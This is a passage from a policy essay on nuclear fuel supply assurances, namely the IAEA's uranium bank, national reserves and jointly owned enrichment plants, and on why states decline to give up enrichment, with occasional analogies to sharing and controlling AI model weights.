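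The IAEA kept the bank small to avoid disturbing the fuel market. It keeps the price it paid for the uranium secret for the same reason, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA buys uranium for LEU Bank*. The bank holds three reloads, less than one percent of the more than 380 that Rauf says are traded each year. A US State Department official told Horner that the bank was for countries whose nuclear programmes were "just starting out", and that India's needs were far too large for it.

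Keeping the stock costs little. The donors' $150 million paid for the uranium and should cover the bank's running costs until 2036. LEU doesn't deteriorate, but the cylinders need regular checks before they can be shipped. According to a Kazakh newspaper report, *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* (Вологодская, 2026), inspectors tested 24 of them with ultrasound in 2023 and the other 36 in 2024, so the plant didn't have to empty and refill them. AI has no close equivalent to this stock, because nobody can store a model's answers to questions that users haven't asked yet. A reserve for AI would have to hold the weights and the computers to run them.

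### The Russian, American and British guarantees

Alldred describes three levels of supply assurance. The first is the ordinary market. If it fails, governments and enrichment companies honour their promises to supply fuel, and if those promises fail too, the IAEA releases uranium from a physical reserve. The last level includes the IAEA's bank and a Russian reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, which was ready nine years before the bank.

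Russia proposed the Angarsk reserve in 2007, and the Board approved it in November 2009 over eight objections. By late 2010 Russia had set aside 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to between 2 and 4.95 percent. The sources clearly give this figure as the weight of the hexafluoride, so the reserve contains about 81 tonnes of uranium, a little less than the IAEA's bank if that holds 90 tonnes of uranium. Harvey, writing before the IAEA had bought any uranium, expected its bank to be about half the size of the Russian one.

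The Angarsk reserve was quick and cheap to set up because Russia already had the uranium and the plant. Yudin puts the cost of preparing the store at about $1 million. Russia also pays for upkeep and safeguards. The conditions for recipients are much like those of the IAEA's bank, and neither requires recipients to forgo enrichment. A claim of supply disruption succeeds if prima facie evidence supports it and no clear information contradicts it. The Director General then notifies Russia, which must issue the export licences and deliver the uranium to the port of St Petersburg. There it passes to the IAEA and almost immediately to the recipient, which pays the market price.

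Russia has no formal veto, but it owns the uranium and holds it on Russian soil until it reaches the port, so a state that has fallen out with Russia has to trust it to honour the agreement. Such a state would have an obvious reason to use a reserve held by someone else.

The American Assured Fuel Supply dates from August 2011. The US Department of Energy diluted surplus weapons uranium to reactor grade, put about 230 tonnes of the diluted uranium in reserve, and sold the rest to pay for the work. This is the largest of the three stocks and the one its owner controls most. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Availability* (2011) offers the uranium to buyers that meet certain nonproliferation criteria when the fuel market is disrupted, and the department itself evaluates the requests. When the United States first announced a reserve, in 2005, the offer did restrict recipients' own enrichment,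 according to Yudin.

Britain instead proposed a guarantee without a fuel stock. Under its Nuclear Fuel Assurance, which the Board approved in March 2011, a supplier state, a recipient state and the IAEA sign an agreement that backs an existing enrichment contract. The supplier state promises not to interrupt deliveries. Under the draft agreement published by the IAEA, the supplier state may make no demands beyond its international obligations and its published export standards. If the Director General certifies that the recipient meets the safeguards conditions, the supplier state must issue the export licences. Britain had also wanted to require an additional protocol, but the approved version doesn't require one.

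| Arrangement | Who holds the uranium | Size | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA LEU Bank | The IAEA, in Kazakhstan | 90 tonnes, probably of uranium | The Director General |
| Angarsk reserve | Russia | 120 tonnes of hexafluoride, or 81 of uranium | The Director General, after which Russia must deliver |
| American Assured Fuel Supply | The US Department of Energy | About 230 tonnes of uranium | The US Department of Energy |
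| Nuclear Fuel Assurance | The usual supplier | No stock | The Director General certifies the recipient, after which the supplier state must license exports |

Unlike a warehouse of uranium, the British scheme costs almost nothing and can cover any quantity, but no court could punish a government that broke its word. Harvey thinks the IAEA's certificate would still help, because a supplier that refused to deliver to a certified state could be accused of acting for purely political reasons. That might deter a government that cares about its reputation as a supplier. A government that has decided to withhold fuel to coerce another state has presumably already accepted the damage to its reputation, so the other state needs actual uranium outside that government's control.

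### Dependence on Russia

The IAEA's bank is in Kazakhstan, but most of its practical transport routes run through Russia. Kazakhstan has no access to the ocean, and the nearest seaport on the rail network that Rauf considers is St Petersburg, several thousand kilometres away. Orano's uranium came by ship to Russia and then by train. Kazatomprom's uranium came from Kazakh mines, but a Russian plant had enriched it.

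In June 2015 the IAEA signed a transit agreement with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, that is meant to keep the agency's shipments through Russia free from interference. According to Rosatom, the IAEA hired its subsidiary Tenex in 2018 to carry uranium across Russia to and from the bank. The IAEA also has a transit agreement with China, which opens a route to the Pacific. No uranium has yet been sent out of the bank by either route.

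This matters because Russia is a major supplier. Guinnessy reported in 2017 that it made fuel for roughly 35 percent of the world market. If Russia cut off a customer, that customer could turn to two international reserves, but one is in Siberia and uranium from the other would have to travel by rail through Russia or take the alternative route through China. Russia might well let the shipment through, since blocking it would break an agreement with the IAEA and alarm every other customer. But the IAEA chose Kazakhstan partly to keep the reserve independent of the big suppliers, and relying on Russia or China for transit makes it somewhat less independent.

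Building more enrichment capacity elsewhere would do more to reduce this dependence than moving the bank. The EFI Foundation's *Fuel Supply for Nuclear Energy Production* (2024) considers import bans as a way to push Russian fuel out of other countries' markets. It warns that producers would need to be confident that the bans would last long enough for them to recover the cost of new plants, perhaps ten years or more.

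### Reactors that need richer uranium

The bank's uranium is enriched to less than 5 percent, which suits almost all of today's power reactors but not the newer designs that need high-assay LEU. Around 2021, the Atlantic Council's *How a HALEU bank could work* counted over seventy advanced reactor projects in the United States and Canada and reported that most of the new designs would need this fuel. At the time, no plant made enough of it for them. Companies wouldn't build such a plant without firm orders for the fuel, and developers couldn't sell their reactors without an assured fuel supply. In late 2024, the EFI Foundation reported that legislators were still searching for an effective approach.

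The Atlantic Council article proposes a bank to break this deadlock. The US government would commit to buying high-assay fuel as producers made it and then sell it to reactor operators. This bank would be meant to create a market, whereas the IAEA's bank backs up a market that already works.

An international reserve of high-assay fuel would also be riskier to supply, because about 235 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent would be enough starting material for a gun-type bomb, compared with about a tonne of ordinary fuel. The present rules would look weak for such material, particularly because they don't require an additional protocol. In principle the IAEA could consent to further enrichment of the uranium it already holds, but the state would then need a company willing to enrich it, and it would be applying to the bank only because it couldn't find a willing supplier.

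### Why no state has used the bank

No state appears to have drawn on the bank. The Ulba plant said nobody had asked for the uranium since the bank began operating in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. In January 2026 all 60 cylinders were still in storage. That year diplomats discussed storing Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent in Kazakhstan. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان.. هل يصبح المحطة الختامية لليورانيوم الإيراني؟* explains that the bank could not have taken it without new legal and technical arrangements.

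The simplest explanation for the full warehouse is that states haven't needed the fuel. Harvey describes the fuel market as generally efficient and reliable, and Rauf wrote in 2015 that the world could enrich more uranium than it used. A state that loses one supplier can usually find another before its reactor runs low. Ukraine had 15 reactors and had long depended on Russia for fuel. After the 2022 invasion, it stopped buying Russian fuel and turned to the American company Westinghouse. The bank's three reloads would have met only a small part of Ukraine's needs, and the bank doesn't address the harder problem of making fuel assemblies for Soviet-designed reactors.

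The bank may have prevented the cut-offs that would have led states to use it. A government that stops fuel deliveries usually wants something in return for resuming them. If its customer can refuel from the bank for three years, the cut-off puts little pressure on the customer, and the supplier loses a contract and some of its reputation. A supplier that foresees this won't stop deliveries, and the bank's uranium goes unused. The IAEA's secretariat described the bank in 2010 as "designed to be used rarely", so its designers hoped the uranium would stay in storage.

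The unused stock fits both explanations equally well. Evidence for deterrence would be a government that considered a cut-off and decided against it because of the bank, but no such case is publicly known. Few are likely, because the bank is needed only when every other supplier refuses to sell. Suppliers are most likely to unite against a state when they suspect it of seeking weapons, and such a state will probably have a safeguards problem before the Board, which makes it ineligible. The bank could still help a small state in good standing that several suppliers refuse to supply for some other political reason, and it probably has some deterrent effect there. It could also help in a general breakdown of the market, but many states would then compete for three reloads. Overall, the market seems to provide most of the protection against cut-offs.

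The bank may also be useful in arguments over enrichment. According to Al Bayan, Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, believes it forces states to explain why they would build costly enrichment plants when they can get fuel without them. It can have this effect even if no one withdraws uranium. But a government planning several reactors can fairly answer that three reloads are not a long-term supply.

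In 2026 the head of Kazakhstan's atomic energy agency announced a national uranium reserve for domestic use only, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan to create 100-year uranium reserve for future nuclear power plants* (2026). It would include unmined deposits, finished fuel assemblies at each future power plant and possibly a stock of LEU. Although Kazakhstan hosts the IAEA's bank, it evidently does not treat the bank as its main protection, which the bank was never meant to be for any country.

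## Jointly owned enrichment plants

A state that draws on a fuel bank owns no part of the plant that enriched the uranium and has no vote on what the plant does. A stronger form of the bargain makes the state a part-owner, in the hope that it will feel secure enough to do without its own plant.

Two European companies, Urenco and Eurodif, have tried joint ownership since the 1970s, and Russia opened a similar enrichment centre in 2007. Urenco suffered the most damaging theft of enrichment technology on record, and one of Eurodif's part-owners never received any fuel.

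### The expert group's options and its two tests

In June 2004 ElBaradei asked a group of experts to compare ways of sharing control over fuel plants. Their report, the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), starts with guarantees of supply that don't change who owns the plants. Enrichment companies, a group of governments or the IAEA itself could give such a guarantee. The bank in Kazakhstan is a guarantee of this kind. The experts expected an IAEA guarantee to require recipients to renounce enrichment and accept an additional protocol, but the bank requires neither. Governments could also go further by converting a national plant into a multinational one or building a new plant together.

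The experts judged each option by how well it assured supply and non-proliferation. Assurance of supply depends on whether the guarantees are credible, the price is competitive and the public will accept the project. Assurance of non-proliferation depends on the risk that someone could divert or steal nuclear material, or pass on the technology. The host could also build a secret plant alongside the declared one, or "break out" by expelling the foreign staff and running the plant for itself.

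It is hard to pass both tests at once, because a partner can be surest of its fuel if it helps run the plant and understands the machines, but this also spreads the technology. The experts therefore distinguished four levels of access to technology: full access, knowing how to assemble and maintain the machines, knowing how to operate them, and none. They also thought the choice of host mattered. A country that already has the technology learns nothing new from hosting a plant, but in any other country a declared plant makes a secret one easier to hide. It gives the host a reason to train engineers and buy parts, and the host can attribute stray traces of enriched uranium to the declared plant.

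A joint plant also needs customers. In 2004 the world's enrichment plants could produce 50 million SWU a year but reactors needed only about 38 million, so a new plant built only to reassure its owners would have struggled to compete.

### Who owns, runs and sees the plants

| | Urenco | Eurodif | Angarsk centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | British, Dutch and German shareholders | France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and, indirectly, Iran | Russia, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia |
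| Operator | The joint company, with a plant in each country | France | Russia |
| Who may see the technology | The three partners | France | Russia |
| Who gets the product | The partners and outside customers | The partners, in proportion to their investment | The members, and other states at the IAEA's request |

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany founded Urenco under the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. According to the IAEA experts, the main motive was commercial, since none of the three countries acting alone could develop centrifuges for its own reactors at a competitive cost. But an enrichment plant on German soil was also politically sensitive at the time, so the first German-owned capacity was built in the Netherlands, in a plant that the two countries owned jointly and an international team ran.

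A committee of the three governments decides political questions, including security, plant sites, technology transfer and which customers are suitable, while managers decide commercial ones. The experts considered this separation a success, though the partnership was often strained. The partners had already spent heavily on their own centrifuge designs, and in 1974 they agreed that each could keep developing its own. They had planned to share the cost of every plant equally, but later let each country own 90 percent of the plant on its territory, and then returned all the plants to single ownership.

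Since a reorganisation in 1993, Urenco has designed its plants mainly in Britain, made its centrifuges in the Netherlands and done its research in Germany. The treaty lets a partner leave on a year's notice. It could then keep its existing plant running but would struggle to build new centrifuges, because the other two would have much of the expertise. The experts wrote only about nuclear plants, and this safeguard would not carry over easily to AI. If several states built a model together and each kept a full copy of the weights, any of them could leave with the whole model.

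Eurodif was much simpler, with one plant at Tricastin in southern France. Only France knew how to make the porous barriers its diffusion process needed. The partners had seats on the board and received enriched uranium in proportion to what they had invested. The experts thought Eurodif was the better model when most partners don't yet have the technology, and Urenco when they do.

Part-owners who cannot see a plant's technology have trouble judging a plan to replace the plant. When Eurodif prepared to switch from diffusion to centrifuges, shareholders other than France could vote on the change but had to rely on France's confidential assessment of the technical risks. A state that part-owned an AI model without access to its weights would be in a similar position whenever the developer wanted to replace the model.

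Eurodif's shareholders also had to pay for their share of the uranium whether they needed it or not. Italy had taken 23 percent of production, then built fewer reactors than planned and tried to renegotiate. As partners reduced their commitments, the French share grew and the company became less multinational.

The Angarsk centre follows Eurodif in most respects. President Vladimir Putin proposed a network of such centres in January 2006, and Russia and Kazakhstan founded this one the next year at an existing Russian enrichment plant. *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Centers*, a chapter by committees of the American and Russian science academies, describes it as a joint-stock company with an advisory committee that includes IAEA representatives. Russia keeps control of the uranium, and the other members may not see the technology or help run the plant.

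Russia initially planned to offer membership in the centre only to countries that were not developing sensitive nuclear technologies themselves. By 2015, Ukraine and Armenia had also joined, and NS Energy described the centre as open to interested parties without restricting their national fuel programmes. The pledge to forgo enrichment had thus weakened, as it did with the fuel bank. The centre also houses the Russian fuel reserve at Angarsk.

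Ukraine's membership did little for its fuel supply after the 2022 invasion, because the plant is in Russia and the two countries were at war.

### How Khan took Urenco's designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. In 1972 he took a job at FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam that worked as a subcontractor for Urenco's Dutch partner. His security clearance was limited, but he was soon visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo.

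India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and a few months later Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help. That autumn Khan spent 16 days at Almelo helping to translate documents on an advanced German centrifuge into Dutch. Frits Veerman, who shared an office with him, saw classified drawings at Khan's home and reported him. In October 1975 FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work. He left for Pakistan in December, supposedly on holiday, and did not come back.

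Khan took designs for Dutch and German centrifuges and the names of the companies that supplied their parts. The list of suppliers was probably as useful as the drawings, because Pakistan could order European components that it could not yet make. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage for writing to former colleagues to ask for more information. An appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not been properly summoned. Ruud Lubbers, who was the Dutch economics minister when Khan left and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that it could follow his activities.

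Joint ownership made this theft easier. The German documents were in a Dutch building, waiting for a translator, because two partners were sharing their designs. Each exchange gave more offices, subcontractors and employees access to secrets, and Khan only had to pass the weakest security check among them. At the time the partners also had complete national programmes, so one site could hold most of what a thief needed.

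But Khan worked for a private subcontractor, not as a partner's delegate or a member of its staff at the plant, and a purely national company might have hired the same subcontractor. National programmes have leaked too, as the wartime American bomb project did to the Soviet Union. The theft is therefore evidence against giving many people access to the designs, but it is little evidence about whether to share profits or votes. No one diverted uranium from Urenco's plants, and diversion is the risk that a multinational staff is best placed to prevent.

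Pakistan needed years to get its centrifuges working, even with the designs. A thief who copied an AI model's weights would have far less to do, because the weights work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable hardware.

### Iran's investment in Eurodif

Iran joined Eurodif under the Shah, who was planning more than twenty power reactors. Sweden had left the company in 1974, and Iran entered through Sofidif, a holding company it set up with France. Sofidif owned a quarter of Eurodif and Iran owned 40 percent of Sofidif, giving Iran an indirect share of 10 percent. Iran also lent France $1 billion towards the plant. A tenth of the plant's 10.8 million SWU a year would have been enough for about seven large reactors, on Holdren's figures.

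Iran had not finished any of its reactors by the 1979 revolution. The new government cancelled most of the programme, stopped its payments to Eurodif and asked for its loan back. Eurodif claimed compensation for the broken contract, and France withheld repayment. The dispute lasted more than a decade and became linked to the French hostages in Lebanon. France repaid part of the loan in 1986 and 1987, and the two governments reached a final settlement of about $1.6 billion in 1991.

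Iran kept its indirect share. After reviving its nuclear programme, it wanted enriched uranium, but France replied that the delivery contract had expired in 1990. Iranian officials have cited the episode ever since as proof that foreign suppliers can't be trusted.

The IAEA experts described Iran's case much more mildly, saying that Iran, like Italy, had a share of production it couldn't use and that it got most of its investment back. Both accounts are incomplete. France did refuse to deliver fuel to a shareholder that asked for it, but Iran had already abandoned the contract and had no power reactor in operation until 2011. Belgium and Spain received their uranium throughout. The case doesn't show how France would have treated a partner that kept paying and then had a political dispute with it.

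The dispute shows that a share in the company did not by itself give Iran a right to fuel. That right depended on a contract that could lapse, and the plant and the uranium were in France. *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Centers* suggests that an agreement between governments not to interrupt supply could make part-ownership more reassuring, but adds that lawyers would still have to work out how to enforce it if the other shareholders blocked delivery.

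Eurodif did succeed in protecting enrichment technology. Iran learned nothing about enrichment from its investment. It got its first centrifuge designs from Khan's network, and those designs originally came from Urenco.

### Sealed centrifuges in France and the United States

Urenco and its partners later found a way to put centrifuges in other countries without sharing the designs. Under this arrangement, called black-box supply, the host receives working equipment but is not allowed to learn how it is made.

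In 2006 the French nuclear company Areva bought half of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which had taken over Urenco's centrifuge research, design and manufacturing. According to *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Centers*, even this half-share gave France no right to see the technology. ETC supplied the centrifuges for Georges Besse 2, the French plant that replaced Eurodif's, and for a Urenco-led plant in New Mexico. In both cases ETC agreed to deliver the machines as black boxes that French and American personnel could not look into.

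The host gets a working enrichment plant and can sell the enriched uranium. The plant's operators control the flow of gas in and out and see the temperatures, pressures and enrichment levels, so they learn how to run the plant. The rotor and its bearings stay hidden inside the centrifuge casing, and the methods of making them stay secret. If ETC builds a factory in the host country to make or assemble the centrifuges, it staffs the factory with its own employees.

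Modern centrifuges are built to run for many years without anyone opening them, and operators can shut off a failed one and leave it in place. ETC handles any work on the sealed parts. Sealing would be much harder with a machine that often broke down, because a technician who repairs a machine learns how it works.

Treaties back up the seals. Before the New Mexico plant could go ahead, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands made an agreement with the United States covering how classified information could enter the country and any information that flowed back to Urenco.

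France and the United States were low-risk hosts because both already had nuclear weapons and decades of experience in enrichment. Neither had much reason to break open a centrifuge casing and start a dispute with its supplier, but a host that wanted a bomb would have a stronger motive.

Such a host might not even need to open the machines. Sealing the centrifuges stops the technology from spreading but doesn't prevent a breakout, because the pipes that connect them are outside the casings, and operators can feed enriched uranium back through the same cascades, as Wood and colleagues described. A government that seized the plant could therefore make bomb material with centrifuges it did not understand, at least until too many of them failed. Sealing a computer abroad that holds AI weights would have the same limit, since the host might misuse the weights without copying them.

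### The proposed consortium with Iran

In spring 2025 the United States and Iran were negotiating through Oman over Iran's enrichment programme. President Donald Trump insisted that Iran not enrich uranium at all, and Iran insisted on enriching it on its own soil. A regional enrichment consortium looked like a way for both to claim success.

Reports differ on who proposed an enrichment consortium of Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program* describes a plan for one, possibly with American involvement, that the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, presented on 11 May. But Dawn quotes an Iranian spokesman who denied that Iran had proposed the idea and said several countries had floated it in the past. In the version in Global Village Space's *Iran offers nuclear partnership to UAE and Saudi Arabia*, the Gulf states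 would take part in enrichment of up to 3.67 percent at Iranian plants, and Iran would share its technology with them.

On 31 May the US envoy, Steve Witkoff, sent Iran a written offer that included a consortium under IAEA and American monitoring. Axios' *U.S. gives Iran updated nuclear deal offer* (2025) traces the idea to Oman and reports that the United States wanted the plants outside Iran. *US proposes interim step in Iran nuclear talks allowing some enrichment* (Fassihi, Sanger and Swan, 2025) reports that the offer would let Iran go on enriching at low levels while the countries negotiated the details. The United States would also help Iran get power reactors, but Iran would have to stop enriching once it began to receive the benefits.

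A senior Iranian official replied that Iran could accept a consortium if it was based in Iran (Axios, *Iran could accept nuclear consortium on its soil, Iranian official says*, 2025). On 4 June Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American offer and said that halting enrichment inside Iran was "out of the question" (Sinaiee, *Island vibes?*, 2025).

The experts' two tests help explain why the plant's location mattered so much. If the plant had been abroad, Iran would have been a shareholder whose fuel another country controlled, as it had been in Eurodif. If the plant had been in Iran, the government could have expelled the foreign staff and kept the centrifuges. Iran would also have had a lawful reason to keep making centrifuge parts and training engineers, and that work could have hidden a secret plant.

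Black-box supply could not have solved this, because Iran already knew how to build centrifuges. If Iran had shared its designs with Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, the consortium would have spread the technology to two more states. Foreign staff at Iranian plants would still have made it harder to divert uranium unnoticed than under a purely national programme. The Washington Institute's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* called such plans face-saving steps that would not cure the underlying problem. That seems right for a plant in Iran. A plant abroad would have helped much more, but only if Iran had also closed its own plants.

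Israel began bombing Iran in mid-June 2025, before the two sides had settled the question. Responsible Statecraft, which argued for a consortium, wrote that Trump had reportedly been considering one that would allow limited enrichment in Iran for a fixed period.

The idea returned in February 2026. Tiền Phong's *Iran có thể gửi một phần uranium làm giàu đến Nga* cites press reports that Iranian officials suggested pausing enrichment for up to three years and creating a regional consortium to make fuel. VietNamNet's *Đề xuất bất ngờ của Iran về làm giàu uranium*, retelling a Guardian report, mentions talks about linking Iran's own programme to an international consortium. Iranian sources denied that anyone had raised this, and Araghchi denied offering a pause. War broke out on 28 February.

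Since then the two governments have argued mostly about Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which has already undergone about 99 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach weapon grade. A memorandum in June required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), but fighting resumed 15 days after the ceasefire. In September Iran offered to dilute the 60 percent stock and then send it to a third party. Wider nuclear talks would come only after the fighting had stopped and the Strait of Hormuz had reopened, according to The National's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026).

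In November the Saudi channel Al Arabiya reported that the United States had accepted a Pakistani-Qatari proposal for enrichment to 3.67 percent inside Iran (Weiss, 2026, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*). The reported terms included the return of IAEA inspectors but no consortium. Less than two weeks later, Al Arabiya reported that the talks had stalled. The United States now wanted written guarantees that Iran would not resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, and Araghchi ruled out sending Iran's enriched uranium abroad. Both of Al Arabiya's reports relied on unnamed sources, so the American concession may never have been firm.

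On 29 November Araghchi said there was nothing new in the negotiations, as Yeni Safak's *Araghchi* reported. Iran was still offering to reopen the strait within two days if the United States lifted its blockade and sanctions. At the start of December 2026 Iran and the United States had not agreed on enrichment, and the consortium was still a proposal with no site.

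## Why states declined to give up enrichment

Few countries with reactors care as much as Iran does about having an enrichment plant. Most buy enriched fuel abroad and have never tried to make their own. Yet many governments that don't enrich uranium have refused to promise that they never will. Their refusal doesn't mean that dozens of countries are planning enrichment plants, but it does mean that reliance on imported fuel isn't enough to show that the nuclear bargain has succeeded.

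### Who enriches and who has promised not to

Nuclear power plants operate in 31 countries, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*. The WISE Uranium Project's *World Nuclear Fuel Facilities*, last updated in January 2026, lists enrichment plants in 14 countries. Two of those, Germany and North Korea, have no working power reactors, which leaves 12 countries with both reactors and enrichment plants and 19 with only reactors. Two of the 19, Canada and Romania, use heavy-water reactors that run on natural uranium, so 17 countries depend on enriched fuel and have no enrichment plant of their own.

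Several of the 12 also depend on imports. Argentina, India, Iran and Pakistan have a combined listed capacity of about 42,000 SWU a year, including Iranian plants that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025. One large reactor needs more than three times that amount.

Many states buy their fuel, but far fewer have promised never to enrich uranium. Among the 17 buyers, the United Arab Emirates made that promise in a binding 2009 agreement with the United States. South Korea made it to North Korea in a 1992 joint declaration, which the North then broke. Taiwan made it to the United States in 2014, but shut down its last reactor in May 2025. Most of the other buyers have never faced a serious demand for such a promise.

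The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of more than 100 mostly developing countries, was the most vocal in refusing. Harvey reports that at the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the movement said it would "reject, in principle, any attempts aimed at discouraging certain peaceful nuclear activities". Only six of the 31 countries that have reactors today are members: Belarus, India, Iran, Pakistan, South Africa and the Emirates. Most of the governments behind the statement were therefore defending an option to enrich uranium that they had no prospect of using soon. The Emirates had already given up that option in 2009.

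### The "inalienable right" in Article IV

Governments that refuse to give up enrichment usually cite Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It recognises that every member has an "inalienable right" to pursue the "research, production and use" of nuclear energy for peaceful ends. The right belongs to all members equally, provided that they keep to the treaty's first two articles. Article II bars members without nuclear weapons from making or acquiring them. Article IV also gives members a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear equipment, materials and information.

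Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't mention enrichment, but many states, including Brazil, Iran and South Africa, read "production" to include making fuel. The treaty's early history supports that reading. In 1968 William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, told the Senate that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II if it was under safeguards. Japan, West Germany and the Netherlands joined the treaty as states without nuclear weapons and built enrichment plants, and other members did not treat those plants as violations.

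American officials have since argued for a narrower reading. During talks with Iran in 2013, Secretary of State John Kerry said that the treaty contains no right to enrich. On this view, Article IV protects nuclear energy in general and leaves suppliers free to decide which technologies they sell. This reading seems right about sales, because a duty to facilitate exchange doesn't oblige anyone to supply a particular machine. It is much less convincing when applied to an enrichment plant that a treaty member builds for itself, opens to inspectors and uses only for fuel.

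The legal dispute over the right to enrich explains less of states' refusal than the speeches about it suggest. A state can have the right and agree not to use it, as the United Arab Emirates did. Many governments object to a rule that would make them surrender the right in return for fuel they can already buy. They would also lose bargaining power, since a state that might enrich can ask for something in exchange for holding back. The IAEA's fuel bank avoids the dispute because states can use it without promising not to enrich.

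### A permanent division into suppliers and customers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty already divides its members into five states that may keep their nuclear weapons and all the others, which may not have any. Many of the others object to a second division, between countries that sell enriched fuel and countries that can only buy it.

President George W. Bush proposed such a division on 11 February 2004, a week after Khan confessed on television to selling centrifuge technology. Bush asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then a body of 40 exporting countries, to refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have "full-scale, functioning" plants. In return, exporters would ensure that states that renounced both technologies could buy reactor fuel at a reasonable price.

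Brazil was still finishing its enrichment plant at Resende. Argentina had a plant at Pilcaniyeu that was not running, and South Africa had closed its own. All three had already enriched uranium and now risked being classed with states that never had. Canada, a major uranium exporter that might one day want to enrich, was also unhappy with the plan. The Suppliers Group never adopted Bush's ban, and in 2011 it agreed instead on conditions for buyers of enrichment technology. One condition was an additional protocol, but the wording let Argentina and Brazil rely for the time being on their joint inspection agency.

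Bush's proposal may even have made enrichment more attractive, because governments that expected to be excluded later had a reason to start soon. Argentina announced in 2006 that it would restart its Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant, and South Africa soon showed renewed interest in enrichment. Both also had commercial reasons, so it's hard to say how much the proposal contributed.

The same suspicion affected the votes on fuel reserves in the IAEA's Board of Governors.

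| | Russian reserve, 27 November 2009 | IAEA bank, 3 December 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| For | 23 | 28 |
| Against | 8: Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa, Venezuela | None |
| Abstained | 3: India, Kenya, Turkey | 6: Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, South Africa, Tunisia, Venezuela |
| Did not vote | Azerbaijan | Pakistan |

Opposition softened only modestly between the two votes, although no state voted "no" the second time. None of the eight states that had voted "no" switched to "yes". Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board by the second vote, Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, and Pakistan did not vote.

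Neither reserve required states to renounce enrichment, so the opponents were objecting to what might come next. Harvey writes that many developing countries saw assurances of supply as a first step towards limits on national enrichment. They had some grounds for this view, since five years earlier Bush had offered assured fuel only to states that renounced enrichment. But the Non-Aligned Movement did not vote as a bloc. Harvey counts 14 of its members on the Board, and at least nine of them must have voted for the IAEA's bank.

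A plan that put every country's plants under the same rules would answer the complaint about division. Austria suggested in 2007 that all civilian enrichment plants should eventually operate through an international fuel bank. Germany proposed an enrichment centre in 2008 on land that a host state would hand over to the IAEA to administer. An existing technology holder would run the machines without letting the other partners see them. Harvey thought neither plan was likely to win approval soon. The Austrian plan would have required the most of countries that already enrich, which have shown little interest in giving up their plants. Germany has closed all its power reactors but still has an enrichment plant at Gronau with a capacity of 3.5 million SWU a year.

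A fuel guarantee can't remove this objection, because it depends on some states supplying fuel and others buying it. The objection could be stronger with AI, since a handful of companies in very few countries train the frontier models.

### The American record as a supplier

In the early 1970s the United States enriched nearly all the reactor fuel used outside the communist countries. Many governments had built American-designed reactors, expecting the United States to supply the fuel. In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new enrichment contracts because existing orders would use all the capacity of its three plants. It gave some foreign customers only conditional contracts, for uranium it might be unable to deliver.

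The halt came from a shortage of enrichment capacity and carried no political demand, but it affected countries planning reactors much as a political cutoff would have. Brazil was among those left with conditional contracts, and in June 1975 it signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The German enrichment process never worked commercially, and the Brazilian navy began secretly developing centrifuges a few years later. Brazil had wanted its own fuel cycle before 1974, but the American halt gave supporters of the idea a strong argument.

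The second shock was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Jimmy Carter signed on 10 March 1978 after the House of Representatives passed it by 411 votes to none and the Senate by 88 to 3. The Act made comprehensive safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to states without nuclear weapons, after a short grace period. It also required the president to renegotiate existing agreements, partly to give the United States more say over reprocessing. Customers that had already signed contracts now had to meet new terms.

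In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel India's reactors at Tarapur for 30 years. American deliveries ended after 1980, and France took over. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 also blocked American fuel for Koeberg, South Africa's first nuclear power station, and for Brazil's American-built reactor at Angra. Argentina lost American enriched uranium for its research reactors and revealed in 1983 that it had built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. The European Community declined for years to renegotiate its agreement as the law required, and American presidents waived the requirement annually to keep exports going.

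To the United States, the law was a reasonable response to India's 1974 nuclear test. None of the four countries that lost supplies had opened all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, and South Africa was secretly building bombs. But other customers noticed that the US Congress could change a contract's terms after they had built a reactor that depended on it. Users of foreign AI models have a similar worry, especially since June 2026, when two models became unavailable abroad.

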